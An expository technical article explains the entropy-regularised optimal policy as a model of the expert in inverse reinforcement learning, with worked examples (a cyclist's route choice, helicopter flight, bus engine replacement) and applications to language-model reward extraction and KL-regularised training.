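# The Entropy-Regularised Optimal Policy as a Model of the Expert in Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reward Extraction

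## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why a model of the expert is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. Researchers call the source of the behaviour the expert, even when it is not very skilled. The expert can be a helicopter pilot or a large collection of web text.

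*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for inferring a reward. An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate the expert can use any reward that leads to good imitation. But for someone who wants to know the expert's real preferences, a wrong reward is a failure even if it reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known success of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight from recorded data, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on that reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres. Writing such a reward by hand is hard. For a car joining a freeway, a reward of +1 for matching the speed of the traffic and −1 for deviating from it leaves out the distance to the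 cars in front and behind, and each omission means more tuning. A reward also transfers better than a copied policy, because a slight change in the environment can make the copied actions wrong while the goal stays the same.

### Decision processes

Most IRL work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

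A cyclist rides to work every morning. She can take the road, which takes 10 minutes, or the canal path, which reaches a drawbridge after 4 minutes. The bridge is down three mornings in four, and the rest of the trip then takes another 4 minutes. When the bridge is up, the rest of the trip takes 8 minutes.

The places she can be (home, bridge down, bridge up, office) are the states, and the road and the path are her actions at home. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, here ¾ and ¼ for the two states of the bridge. If she cares only about time, her reward for each leg is minus the minutes it takes. The horizon is the number of steps before the process ends, here at most two. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ².

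With γ = 1, the path has an expected total reward of −4 + ¾(−4) + ¼(−8) = −9, compared with −10 for the road. These totals are the Q-values of the two actions. With γ = 0.5, the second leg would count half as much, and the path's Q-value would be −6.5.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state on. If a cyclist takes the path on 95% of mornings, the value of home is −9.05. Under the optimal policy, which always takes the path, it is −9.

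Three more tools come from probability theory:

- Entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms it is 0 for a cyclist who always takes the path, about 0.20 for the 95% cyclist and 0.69 for one who tosses a coin.
- The KL divergence of p from q, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only when they match. The 95% cyclist is about 0.49 away from the coin-tosser.
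- Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities: exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum. Scores of −9 and −10 become 0.73 and 0.27. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature beforehand makes the result sharper when the temperature is low and flatter when it is high.

### The inverse problem

Now the reward is hidden from an observer who knows the map and how the bridge behaves. The observer watches the cyclist for some weeks and wants to infer what she cares about.

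Engineers studied this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, a rule that sets a machine's controls based on its state, and asked for all the performance measures that would make it optimal. Kalman answered this completely for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. A stable law for such a system is optimal exactly when a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. In practice, this means feedback has to dampen the effect of variations in the components.

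A year later Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied the method to people. They used published mathematical models of human operators to compute what those operators might be optimising. The data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with the idea that people do optimise. They also found a problem that persists today, which is that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function. To rule out absurd cases in advance, they required stability and two other properties that control engineers consider desirable.

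Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, one hope was to get computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify directly. Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two need the expert's whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what an observer has.

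### Why perfect optimality fails

The obvious assumption, that the expert behaves optimally, fails in two ways. Under this assumption, the observer need only find rewards that make the observed behaviour the best available.

One problem is that too many rewards make the observed behaviour optimal. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the cyclist's. The zero reward therefore fits any behaviour, and an observer who accepts it has learned nothing. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue. They proposed heuristics that prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. These heuristics rule out the zero reward, but they are still a way of breaking ties, and many non-zero rewards also fit the same behaviour.

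The heuristics do not solve the other problem, which is that real experts make mistakes. Suppose the observer watches for twenty mornings and sees the cyclist take the path nineteen times and the road once, perhaps because the cyclist was half asleep. A perfectly optimal agent never takes a strictly worse action, so any reward that makes the path strictly better gives that one morning, and therefore the whole record, a probability of zero. Rewards that make the road strictly better fail in the same way on the other nineteen mornings. The only rewards left are those under which the two routes tie exactly, including the zero reward, which is the least informative answer. Because of one mistake, the observer cannot use the other nineteen mornings as evidence that the cyclist prefers the path.

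The observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's reward determines its policy. The model must give every action some probability, so that a slip counts as weak evidence against a reward instead of contradicting it. If the cyclist picks her route by a softmax, at temperature 1, over the expected total rewards, the zero reward gives each route a 50% chance each morning. A reward that puts the path 2.9 points ahead gives the path a 95% chance. It makes this particular record nearly 20,000 times as likely as the zero reward does, so the observer can now say that it fits better.

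However, the inferred gap depends heavily on the assumed temperature. At temperature 2, the observer would infer a gap of 5.9 points from the same twenty mornings. The real gap is one minute, which the observer would infer only by assuming a temperature of about 0.34. The observer can't tell from the record of rides which temperature is right.

Skalse and Abate list three behavioural models as the common ones in IRL:

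- Optimality: the expert always takes an action with the highest expected total reward.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the action's expected total reward if every later choice is optimal, and β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions.
- Maximum causal entropy: the expert maximises expected total reward plus α times the entropy of its action choices, which makes it the entropy-regularised optimal policy, or soft-optimal policy for short.

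Researchers often trace the Boltzmann model to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single best guess. The maximum-entropy approach goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, who used it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to assign probabilities to whole sequences of decisions.

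For the cyclist, who makes only one real choice, the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models are the same when β = 1/α. Over several choices in a row, they differ because the Boltzmann expert rates its current action as if all its later actions will be optimal, whereas the soft-optimal expert accounts for the randomness in its later actions. The word "causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows by then, not on what happens later.

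Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the maximum causal entropy version the most popular formulation of IRL. They say the entropy bonus solves the problem of slips because it lets the observer treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Any set of demonstrations then has a non-zero probability, even one that no interesting reward would make perfectly optimal. People's mistakes may not be random in this way, however, and Skalse and Abate consider all three models far simpler than the true relationship between preferences and actions.

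### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit.

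This is already a decision process, and the language model is its policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, step through a small case. The starting state is "The color of the sky". The model picks the action "is", so the next state is "The color of the sky is". Then it picks "blue". The correspondence with the cyclist is close:

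| | Cyclist | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where she is | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | Road or path | The next token |
| Transition | Partly chance (the bridge) | Append the token |
| Horizon | Two steps | The maximum length of the response |
| Policy | Her habits | The next-token probabilities |
| Reward | Minus the minutes | Missing, unless someone supplies one |

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that in text generation the chosen token determines the next state, so all the randomness lies in the policy. They add that the discount factor γ is commonly 1. Sun and van der Schaar note that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is then worth as much as a correct answer of 300. A smaller γ would favour shorter answers.

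The policy comes from next-token prediction. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's parameters to maximise the log-probability of each actual next token in a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, where a learner copies what the expert (here, whoever wrote the text) did in each state, without inferring what the expert wanted.

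Rewards usually enter at a later stage and from outside. Annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is 73%, the same as for the cyclist's two routes at temperature 1, because σ is softmax with two options. Ordinary reward modelling therefore also assumes a model of behaviour, in this case the annotator's.

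Early reward models scored narrow qualities such as the usefulness of a summary. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a shift towards general-purpose reward models that score responses across many tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model they started with. The penalty keeps the new policy from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

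Collecting preferences is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues propose computing a reward from the probabilities a language model already assigns instead. For their guarantees, they assume that the expert behind the text is the soft-optimal policy for some unknown true reward. This is a strong assumption about the people who write web text. A model may give "blue" a high probability after "The color of the sky is" because writers prefer true sentences to false ones, or because people repeat the phrase as a stock example. The probability could be the same in both cases, so inferring a reward from it requires assumptions about how the expert chooses what to write.

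## How reward determines the entropy-regularised optimal policy

An agent that maximises reward alone has no reason to randomise, since mixing in a worse action lowers its expected total reward. The soft-optimal agent also receives α times the entropy of its choice at every step, so it gives up some reward for a less predictable policy. The exact amount can be derived with a little calculus.

### One decision

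Take a single state in which each action a has a known Q-value, Q(a). The agent picks the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

and the probabilities must sum to one. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown number η times the amount by which the sum falls short of one. Setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero then gives

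Q(a) − α log π(a) − α − η = 0.

The solution is π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) times a factor that is the same for every action. Since the probabilities sum to one, that factor must be one over Σ exp(Q(a)/α), which makes the policy a softmax at temperature α. With the soft value V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α), the same policy is

π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α).

Kang (2026) derives the formula this way in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and points out that the objective is strictly concave, so the maximum is unique.

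Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives Q(a) − α log π(a) = V for every action. A rarely chosen action brings less reward, but its larger entropy term exactly offsets the difference. Because the sum is V for every action, V is also the policy's total score.

For the cyclist with Q-values of −9 for the path and −10 for the road, the scores at α = 1 are:

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
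|---|---|---|---|
| Always the path | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Path 73%, road 27% (softmax) | −9.27 | 0.58 | −8.69 |
| Coin toss | −9.5 | 0.69 | −8.81 |

The softmax cyclist loses 0.27 minutes a morning on average and gains 0.58 in entropy. Any other policy falls short of V by exactly α times its KL divergence from the softmax policy. The shortfall is 0.12 for the coin toss and 0.31 for always taking the path. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) use this identity in their proofs in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*.

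### Several decisions in a row

When more choices follow, the value of an action has to include the entropy that the agent will earn later. Three equations describe the solution:

- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], where r is the immediate reward and the expectation is over the next state s′.
- V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), where the sum is over the actions available in s.
- π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

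The first two are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equations are the same except that V(s) is the largest Q-value in the state. V(s) includes the entropy of the current choice, but Q(s,a) leaves it out because the agent has already picked a.

If the process has a last step, backward induction solves the equations, as Levine (2018) describes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. At the last step, Q is just the reward because nothing follows, and the one-decision formula gives the policy and V for every state. One step earlier, the agent can treat V as the reward for reaching each next state, because V is the most it can obtain from there. The Q-values at this step are then known, so the same formula applies. Repeating this back to the first step gives the whole policy.

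Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, with no reward for the choice itself, no discounting and α = 1. A leads to a state with one final option, and B leads to a state with two. Each final option gives a reward of 1.

| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Final options | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Soft value | log(e) = 1 | log(e + e) = 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69 |
| Soft-optimal probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary optimal Q | 1 | 1 |
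| Boltzmann-rational probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent earns a reward of 1 whichever action it takes, but it picks B twice as often because B lets it randomise once more. A state with n equally good options is worth α log n more than a state with one such option. The soft-optimal agent will give up some reward for the chance to randomise again. If the two options after B were worth only 0.5 each, the soft value there would be 1.19, and the agent would still choose B 55% of the time.

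Boltzmann rationality, which applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-values, has no such effect, because the maximum over two equal options is the same as the maximum over one. Haarnoja and colleagues call the soft-optimal policy a Boltzmann distribution too, but that policy applies the softmax to soft Q-values.

Ziebart and colleagues used nearly the same example against the Boltzmann model. On their map, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch. The Boltzmann model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while their model gives each route a third. They add that under the Boltzmann model, the probabilities change for the return trip, where the routes split at different points, and the most rewarding policy may not be the most probable one. These are good reasons to prefer their model if the expert chooses among whole routes.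 But if a driver decides at each junction and ignores how many routes lie beyond it, the 50/25/25 split is correct.

The choice of model also changes what an observer infers. If an observer sees the agent pick B two times in three and assumes Boltzmann rationality at temperature 1, they will conclude that B leads to 0.69 more reward than A. An observer who assumes soft optimality can explain the same behaviour with no difference in reward.

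### Processes with no last step

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. When the process can go on forever, one can instead start from any guess for the Q-values, put it into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equations, and repeat with the result. With a discount factor below one, this always converges to the same Q-values.

Both Haarnoja and colleagues and Kang give this short proof. Suppose two guesses differ by at most ε at every state and action. Raising all the Q-values in a state by ε raises V by exactly ε, and raising only some of them raises V by less, so the two versions of V also differ by at most ε. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and discounting then multiplies it by γ. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, which makes the update a contraction. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the difference at least a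 hundredfold. The update cannot have two different solutions, because it would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

With γ = 1 and no last step, the argument fails and a solution may not exist. Ziebart and colleagues noted that their sums can diverge even when every reward is negative. Suppose a state has an exit with reward 0 and two loops back to itself, each with reward −0.5. At α = 1, choosing between the loops with equal probability adds an entropy bonus of 0.69, which is more than the 0.5 lost on each loop, so the agent gains by looping forever and V is infinite. A language model with a maximum response length doesn't have this problem, because the limit guarantees a last step and backward induction works with γ = 1.

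Levine also interprets the discount as a chance of stopping. An agent with discount factor γ behaves like an undiscounted agent whose process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, after which it receives no further reward.

### What the temperature does

Dividing every reward by the temperature α and then setting the temperature to 1 leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Researchers keep α separate mostly for convenience.

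For a single decision, the soft value V lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus α log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. As α goes to zero, V approaches the largest Q-value and the probability of taking a best action approaches one. As α grows, the differences between Q-values affect the policy less, and it approaches uniform. The cyclist takes the path on more than 99.99% of mornings at α = 0.1, on 73% at α = 1 and on 52% at α = 10.

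Over several decisions, the policy also depends on how many continuations follow each action, as the example with A and B shows. The soft value after B is 1 + α log 2, so B's advantage divided by α is always log 2, and the agent picks B two times in three at every temperature. Near zero temperature, the agent splits ties according to the number of equally good continuations, whereas a Boltzmann agent would split them evenly. At very high temperatures, the undiscounted agent chooses evenly among whole paths, but may not choose evenly among the actions at each step.

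Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that when α is above zero, every action has a positive probability, however bad it is, because an exponential is never zero. They contrast this with ordinary optimal agents, whose choices do not vary smoothly with the reward. As the path's expected time rises past ten minutes, a reward-maximising cyclist switches from always taking the path to never taking it, while the soft-optimal cyclist's probability of taking it falls smoothly through one half.

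### Other kinds of regularisation

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replace the entropy bonus with a general penalty Ω(π) on the policy in each state. They require only that Ω be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The value of a state is then the maximum over π of Σ π(a)Q(a) − Ω(π), which is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of Ω. The gradient of this transform with respect to the Q-values is the policy that attains the maximum. When Ω is minus the entropy, the transform is log Σ exp Q(a), and its gradient is softmax.

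Most of the results above carry over. The regularised problem has a unique optimal policy, and the update is still a contraction. Geist and colleagues also show that regularisation makes the agent lose at most the range of Ω divided by 1 − γ in ordinary reward. For entropy at temperature α, this bound is α log|A|/(1 − γ), or 6.9 with two actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.9. This is a worst case over all rewards, and the actual loss can be much smaller.

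Not every regulariser gives all actions a positive probability. One of their examples is the Tsallis entropy, for which Ω(π) = ½(Σ π(a)² − 1). With two actions, the better one then has probability (1 + gap)/2, up to a maximum of 1. The cyclist would take the path 75% of the time if it were half a minute faster, and always if it were a full minute faster. If she cared only about time, this model would again give probability zero to the one morning on which she took the road. An observer who wants to allow for any mistake therefore needs Shannon entropy, or another penalty that keeps all probabilities above zero.

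### Weighting whole trajectories

The 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues started from whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) rather than decisions at each step. It assigned each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the example with A and B, the three trajectories each have a reward of 1, so each has probability 1/3, which agrees with the soft-optimal policy.

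The agreement is exact whenever transitions are deterministic and γ = 1. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of its action probabilities, which is the exponential of the sum of (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α over its steps. Since only one next state is possible, Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + V(s′), and the V(s′) from each step cancels the −V(s) from the next. Only the total reward and the soft value of the starting state s₀ remain:

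P(trajectory) = exp((total reward − V(s₀))/α).

The soft value of the start state is therefore α times the logarithm of the sum over all trajectories. With γ below one, the terms no longer cancel, so the two rules differ even when transitions are deterministic.

They also come apart when transitions are random. In that case, the 2008 rule multiplies the exponential of a trajectory's reward by the probability of the chance events in it. For the cyclist at α = 1, there are three trajectories:

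- Path with the bridge down, 8 minutes: ¾ × exp(−8).
- Path with the bridge up, 12 minutes: ¼ × exp(−12).
- Road, 10 minutes: exp(−10).

After normalisation, the rule gives the path a probability of 85%, compared with 73% under the soft-optimal policy. The rule also greatly understates how often the bridge is up. Among the trajectories that use the path, the bridge is up in only 0.6%, although it is really up on one morning in four.

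The error grows as the bad outcome gets worse. Suppose the rest of the trip takes 80 minutes when the bridge is up. The path then takes 27 minutes on average, against 10 for the road, and a soft-optimal cyclist would choose it about once in 24 million mornings. The 2008 rule still gives the path a probability of 85%, because it gives almost no weight to the trajectory with the bridge up and leaves the good one at its full weight.

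Levine explains this through the value of an action. Working backwards through the trajectory weights gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

where the soft Bellman equation has the plain expectation of V(s′). The exponential makes the best outcome dominate, so the result is never lower than the plain expectation and is higher whenever the outcomes differ in value. In effect, the model assumes an agent with some control over chance, which pays a cost for moving the odds away from their true values. A cyclist who could do this would keep the bridge down. Levine's correction is to fix the transition probabilities at their true values and optimise only the policy. The plain expectation then returns, and with it the soft Bellman equations.

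Ziebart and colleagues knew that their formula for random transitions was an approximation. They used it because the exact calculation was intractable, and they assumed that randomness had a limited effect on behaviour. Their own application did not need the formula, because they modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic network of more than 300,000 segments.

The causal version, which Ziebart developed later, counts only the entropy from the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a whole trajectory into this part and a part from the transitions. Maximising the sum of the two favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The cyclist, for example, would earn a bonus of 0.56 for each trip by the path just because she cannot predict the bridge.

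Text generation is deterministic in this sense, so researchers can weight whole responses by the exponential of their reward without this error. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, do so to learn a reward for each step of a language model's reasoning from expert solutions. They also train the language model itself with an entropy bonus, arguing that the optimal policy would otherwise be deterministic and its text might degenerate. If some of the text comes from outside the model, such as a user's reply or web search results, transitions are random, and weighting whole conversations this way would again be too optimistic.

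### Staying close to a reference policy

Training a language model with reinforcement learning usually involves a penalty for moving away from an existing model rather than a bonus for entropy. Let μ(a|s) be the probabilities of this reference policy. In one decision, the agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)).

The only change to the earlier derivation is an extra term, α log μ(a), in each derivative. The solution is

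π(a) = μ(a) exp((Q(a) − V)/α), with V = α log Σ μ(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

The agent starts from the reference probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of the Q-values. One can also include the reference in the reward, as Levine notes for the equivalent case of a prior over actions. An agent with reward r and a KL penalty behaves exactly like one with reward r + α log μ(a|s) and an entropy bonus, so the soft Bellman equations and backward induction apply as before.

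Suppose a reference model gives two answers to a question with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer answer's reward is 2 points higher. At α = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the rarer answer's probability rises to 45%. At α = 0.5, it rises to 86%. At very high temperatures, the policy approaches the reference instead of becoming uniform. An answer that the reference never gives stays at zero probability whatever its reward, so the policy has full support only if the reference does.

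For whole responses, the same cancellation as before gives

P(response) = μ(response) exp((total reward − V(prompt))/α)

with no discounting and deterministic transitions. This formula ties the ratio of two models' probabilities to a reward.

Entropy regularisation is KL regularisation with a uniform reference policy. The KL divergence of π from a uniform distribution over |A| actions is log|A| minus the entropy of π, so penalising the divergence and rewarding the entropy differ only by a constant. Geist and colleagues state this for a fixed set of actions. The constant is α log|A| per decision, and it has no effect on the optimal policy if every trajectory has the same number of decisions and every decision has the same number of actions.

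Otherwise it matters. In the example with A and B, a reference that is uniform in each state gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, because the penalty cancels the bonus for having two options. To get back to 1/3 and 2/3, the reference has to be uniform over the three complete paths, which means choosing A only a third of the time. Language models choose from the same vocabulary at every step, but their responses vary in length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an entropy bonus adds 10.8α more per token than a KL penalty against a uniform reference, which favours longer responses.

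The reference can also change during training. Geist and colleagues analyse methods that use each round's policy as the reference for the next. If the Q-values stayed the same, each round would multiply the probabilities by exp(Q(a)/α), so after k rounds the effective temperature would be α/k. Such methods therefore target the ordinary optimal policy, even though each round solves a regularised problem. With a fixed reference, the temperature stays at α and the final policy remains a compromise between maximising reward and staying close to the reference.

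## Why experts are modelled this way

The soft-optimal agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Few people think that cyclists or writers want to be unpredictable, so researchers have justified the model in four other ways. One justification concerns what an observer should believe when the data leave a question open, one comes from the economics of choice, one assumes that making decisions takes effort, and one is that the model is easy to work with. All four lead to a softmax, but they differ on why the expert's choices vary, and therefore on whether an unusual choice is a mistake.

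### The observer's ignorance

The original argument within IRL starts from features, which are measurable properties of behaviour, such as the number of minutes or left turns in a trip. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w. The expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals. An imitator can therefore earn the same expected reward as the expert, without knowing the weights, by matching the expert's average feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues took this result from Abbeel and Ng.

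Usually, many policies match the averages. Suppose the cyclist also has a route through the park, which takes 12 minutes, and the observer knows only that her trips average 9.3 minutes. All of these policies fit:

| Policy | Path (9 min) | Road (10 min) | Park (12 min) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the park | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.61 |
| Never the road | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Most random | 74.5% | 23.2% | 2.3% | 0.64 |

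The first two policies rule out a route, although nothing in the average supports doing so. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random policy, following the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the principle to random transitions, and *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) also used this version to compute equilibria in sequential games. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still justifies the choice in the same way, describing the resulting policy as "the least biased explanation of the data".

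The reward appears when one solves the problem. The observer maximises the causal entropy of the policy subject to matching the expert's features. With a Lagrange multiplier for each feature, collected in w, the quantity to maximise is

entropy of π + w · (expected features under π − the expert's average features).

The expert's average features do not depend on π, so for any given w the best policy maximises w · (expected features) plus entropy. This is the entropy-regularised objective with α = 1 and reward w · φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) lists the features of an action. The multipliers w are the reward weights. The observer introduced entropy as a rule for choosing among policies, but the resulting policy is the same as if the agent valued entropy.

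To find the weights, an algorithm starts from a guess, solves the soft Bellman equations and compares the policy's average features with the expert's. If the policy's average for a feature is higher than the expert's, the algorithm lowers that feature's weight, and repeats this until the averages match. For the three routes, it ends with a weight of −1.17 per minute. Gleave and Toyer show that, given enough demonstrations, the same steps maximise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour under the soft-optimal model.

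Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case expected log loss when predicting the expert's next action. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurred, and the worst case is over all behaviour that matches the known averages. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, gives this guarantee as the reason to stay as uncertain as the data allow.

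For a single decision, this can be proved from the policy's log loss on action a, which is V − w · φ(a). The expected loss therefore depends on the expert's true habits only through the average features, which the observer knows. In the example, the expected loss is 0.64 whether the cyclist never takes the park, never takes the road or follows the most random policy. If she follows the most random policy, any other forecast has a higher expected loss, so its worst-case expected loss is higher too. A forecast that gave the park zero probability would have an infinite loss the first time she rode through it.

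The guarantee covers only predictions, and it holds only for an observer who has chosen suitable features and knows the transition probabilities. It does not show that w represents what the expert wants. Ziebart and colleagues write that the utilities in their model are "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". Gleave and Toyer consider it only "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as reward weights. Their justification is that the soft Bellman equations resemble the ordinary ones.

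The argument also weakens when the reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features. Gleave and Toyer note that one can still fit a neural network's reward by maximum likelihood, which seems to work well in practice, but the feature-matching justification no longer applies. The argument is weaker for language models too, because anyone who has the model can compute its probability for every token after any text. They already know the whole policy, so they don't need a principle for choosing among policies that fit the data.

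Still, the inferred weights can be useful. Ziebart and colleagues simulated a hovering helicopter and produced five imperfect flights by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. An older method performed poorly because it looked for a cost function that made these flights optimal, and none existed. Maximum causal entropy also inferred a cost function, and the controller optimal for it did at least as well as the noisy flights on the true cost, and often better. It could improve on them because the experimenters had added the noise as error, and the new controller left it out. With a human expert, the observer does not know whether the randomness is error.

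### Private information

Economists had reached the softmax formula much earlier by assuming that each person picks the option they like best, without randomising. Daniel McFadden developed this approach in the early 1970s, and recalled in Access Magazine that he started from a population whose tastes vary. As the cost of an option changes, some people reach the point where they switch to another. The probability of a choice is the share of people whose tastes favour it.

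*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) extended this to decisions with future consequences. The expert was Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it for roughly $8,000. His recorded replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, whereas if mileage were all that mattered, the optimal rule would be to replace every engine once it passed a fixed mileage.

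The usual remedy was to add a random error to the optimal rule. Rust objected that random departures from the optimum contradict the theory's assumption that the expert chooses optimally. He instead treated the error as information that the expert has but the statistician does not observe. Zurcher, for instance, could listen to an engine, while the model contained only its mileage.

Formally, the agent sees a private shock ε(a) for each action and picks the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a). The observer knows only how the shocks vary. The standard assumption is that they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale α, so that the probability of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x/α)). The softmax then follows in four steps:

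1. If ε has this distribution, exp(−ε/α) has the distribution of a waiting time for an event that happens at random at an average rate of one per unit of time.
2. Multiplying by exp(−Q(a)/α) gives T(a) = exp(−(Q(a) + ε(a))/α), which is a waiting time for an event with rate exp(Q(a)/α).
3. The action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a) has the smallest T(a), so the agent picks the action whose event would happen first.
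4. Among independent events of this kind, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

The last step gives exp(Q(a)/α)/Σ exp(Q(b)/α), which is softmax at temperature α. The temperature is therefore the scale of the Gumbel shocks, which have a standard deviation of about 1.28α. The cyclist who took the path on 95% of mornings had an inferred temperature of 0.34 minutes. Private considerations, such as a letter to post on the morning she took the road, would explain her whole record if they had a standard deviation of 26 seconds for each route.

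In this account, the entropy bonus is part of what the agent gets from its choices. If the shocks average zero, the expected total from the best action is V, the soft value. Kang also derives the average shock of the action the agent picks, −α log π(a). Averaged over the agent's choices, this is α times the entropy. At α = 1, the cyclist takes the road on 27% of mornings, when its shock averages 1.31 minutes, so the road is then worth −10 + 1.31 = −8.69 to her. On the other mornings, the path is worth the same, −9 + 0.31 = −8.69. This also explains why an agent would give up some reward for the chance to choose again later, since it will know the new shocks by then and can take the best option.

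For decisions with later consequences, Rust also had to assume that this month's shock carries no information about next month's shocks or mileage beyond what the observer can already see. Rust called this a strong assumption, and it is doubtful for engines, since one that sounds bad in March will probably still sound bad in April. If the assumption holds, the agent's choices satisfy the soft Bellman equations. Kang proves that the economists' model and the entropy-regularised model then have the same Q-values, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) adds that the inferred rewards are identical.

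The observer, however, chooses the Gumbel distribution. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the method built on it the most widely used of its time and attributed its appeal to computational simplicity. They considered one of the method's properties, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, quite unrealistic in many situations. They instead used normally distributed shocks, which can be correlated across options.

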